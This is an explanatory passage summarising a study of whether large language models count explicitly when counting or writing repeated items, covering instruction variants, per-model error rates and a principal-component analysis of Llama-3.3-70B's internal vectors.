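A tally only helps if the model writes one. Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025), in *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, studied at the University of Padua whether models start to count without being told to. They gave models two tasks with targets of 10 to 100 items. In one, the model had to say how many times a letter or word occurred in a string. In the other, it had to write a letter or word a given number of times. The instructions came in four versions:

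- count explicitly, using numbers or other marks to keep track
- no advice on how to do the task
- count mentally, without writing any marks
- do not count at all

With the explicit instruction, the models examined counted systematically in every valid trial of the writing task, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no errors. With no advice, only Gemini 2.5 Pro counted systematically, and only in one trial. These findings cover only the text of the answers in the writing task. GPT-5 may have counted in its hidden reasoning before answering, and its average error was almost the same under all four instructions.

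Across both tasks, Llama-3.3-70B's average error was 21% of the target when it counted explicitly, 69% with no advice and 132% when it was told not to count. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, did better when told not to count, with an average error of 79%, compared with 138% when told to count. In the writing task, many of its errors arose when it copied a correct list from its reasoning into the final answer.

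Counting a given string remained difficult even with explicit marks. A model could fail by copying the string wrongly or by miscounting it, and the study could not separate the two causes. In one trial, GPT-4.1 copied the wrong number of letters and then counted that copy correctly. In another, it wrote the word "storm" in seven rows of ten, marked off only six rows, and still answered 70.

Hou and colleagues also looked at Llama-3.3-70B's last-layer vectors while it wrote "apple" a given number of times. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. When the model counted without numbering the words, the vectors' positions along the two main directions changed steadily with each word, with correlations of at least 0.83 and −0.88, and traced a horseshoe-shaped curve. When it numbered the words, this steady change largely disappeared,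 and the position along the main direction dipped at every multiple of ten.

They interpret the curve as a possible internal counter, and suggest that a model that writes numbers does not need one because it can continue from the last number it wrote. That fits the way models read totals from a finished tally. But in mental counting, the number of words written is also the position in the text, so the curve could represent position. The last layer mainly encodes the next token, and when that token is nearly always "apple", even a weak position signal can account for much of the variation. When the model also writes numbers, the changing digits could hide a counter that is still there. Steering the vectors along the curve and checking whether the model stops early or late would show whether it uses them to count.
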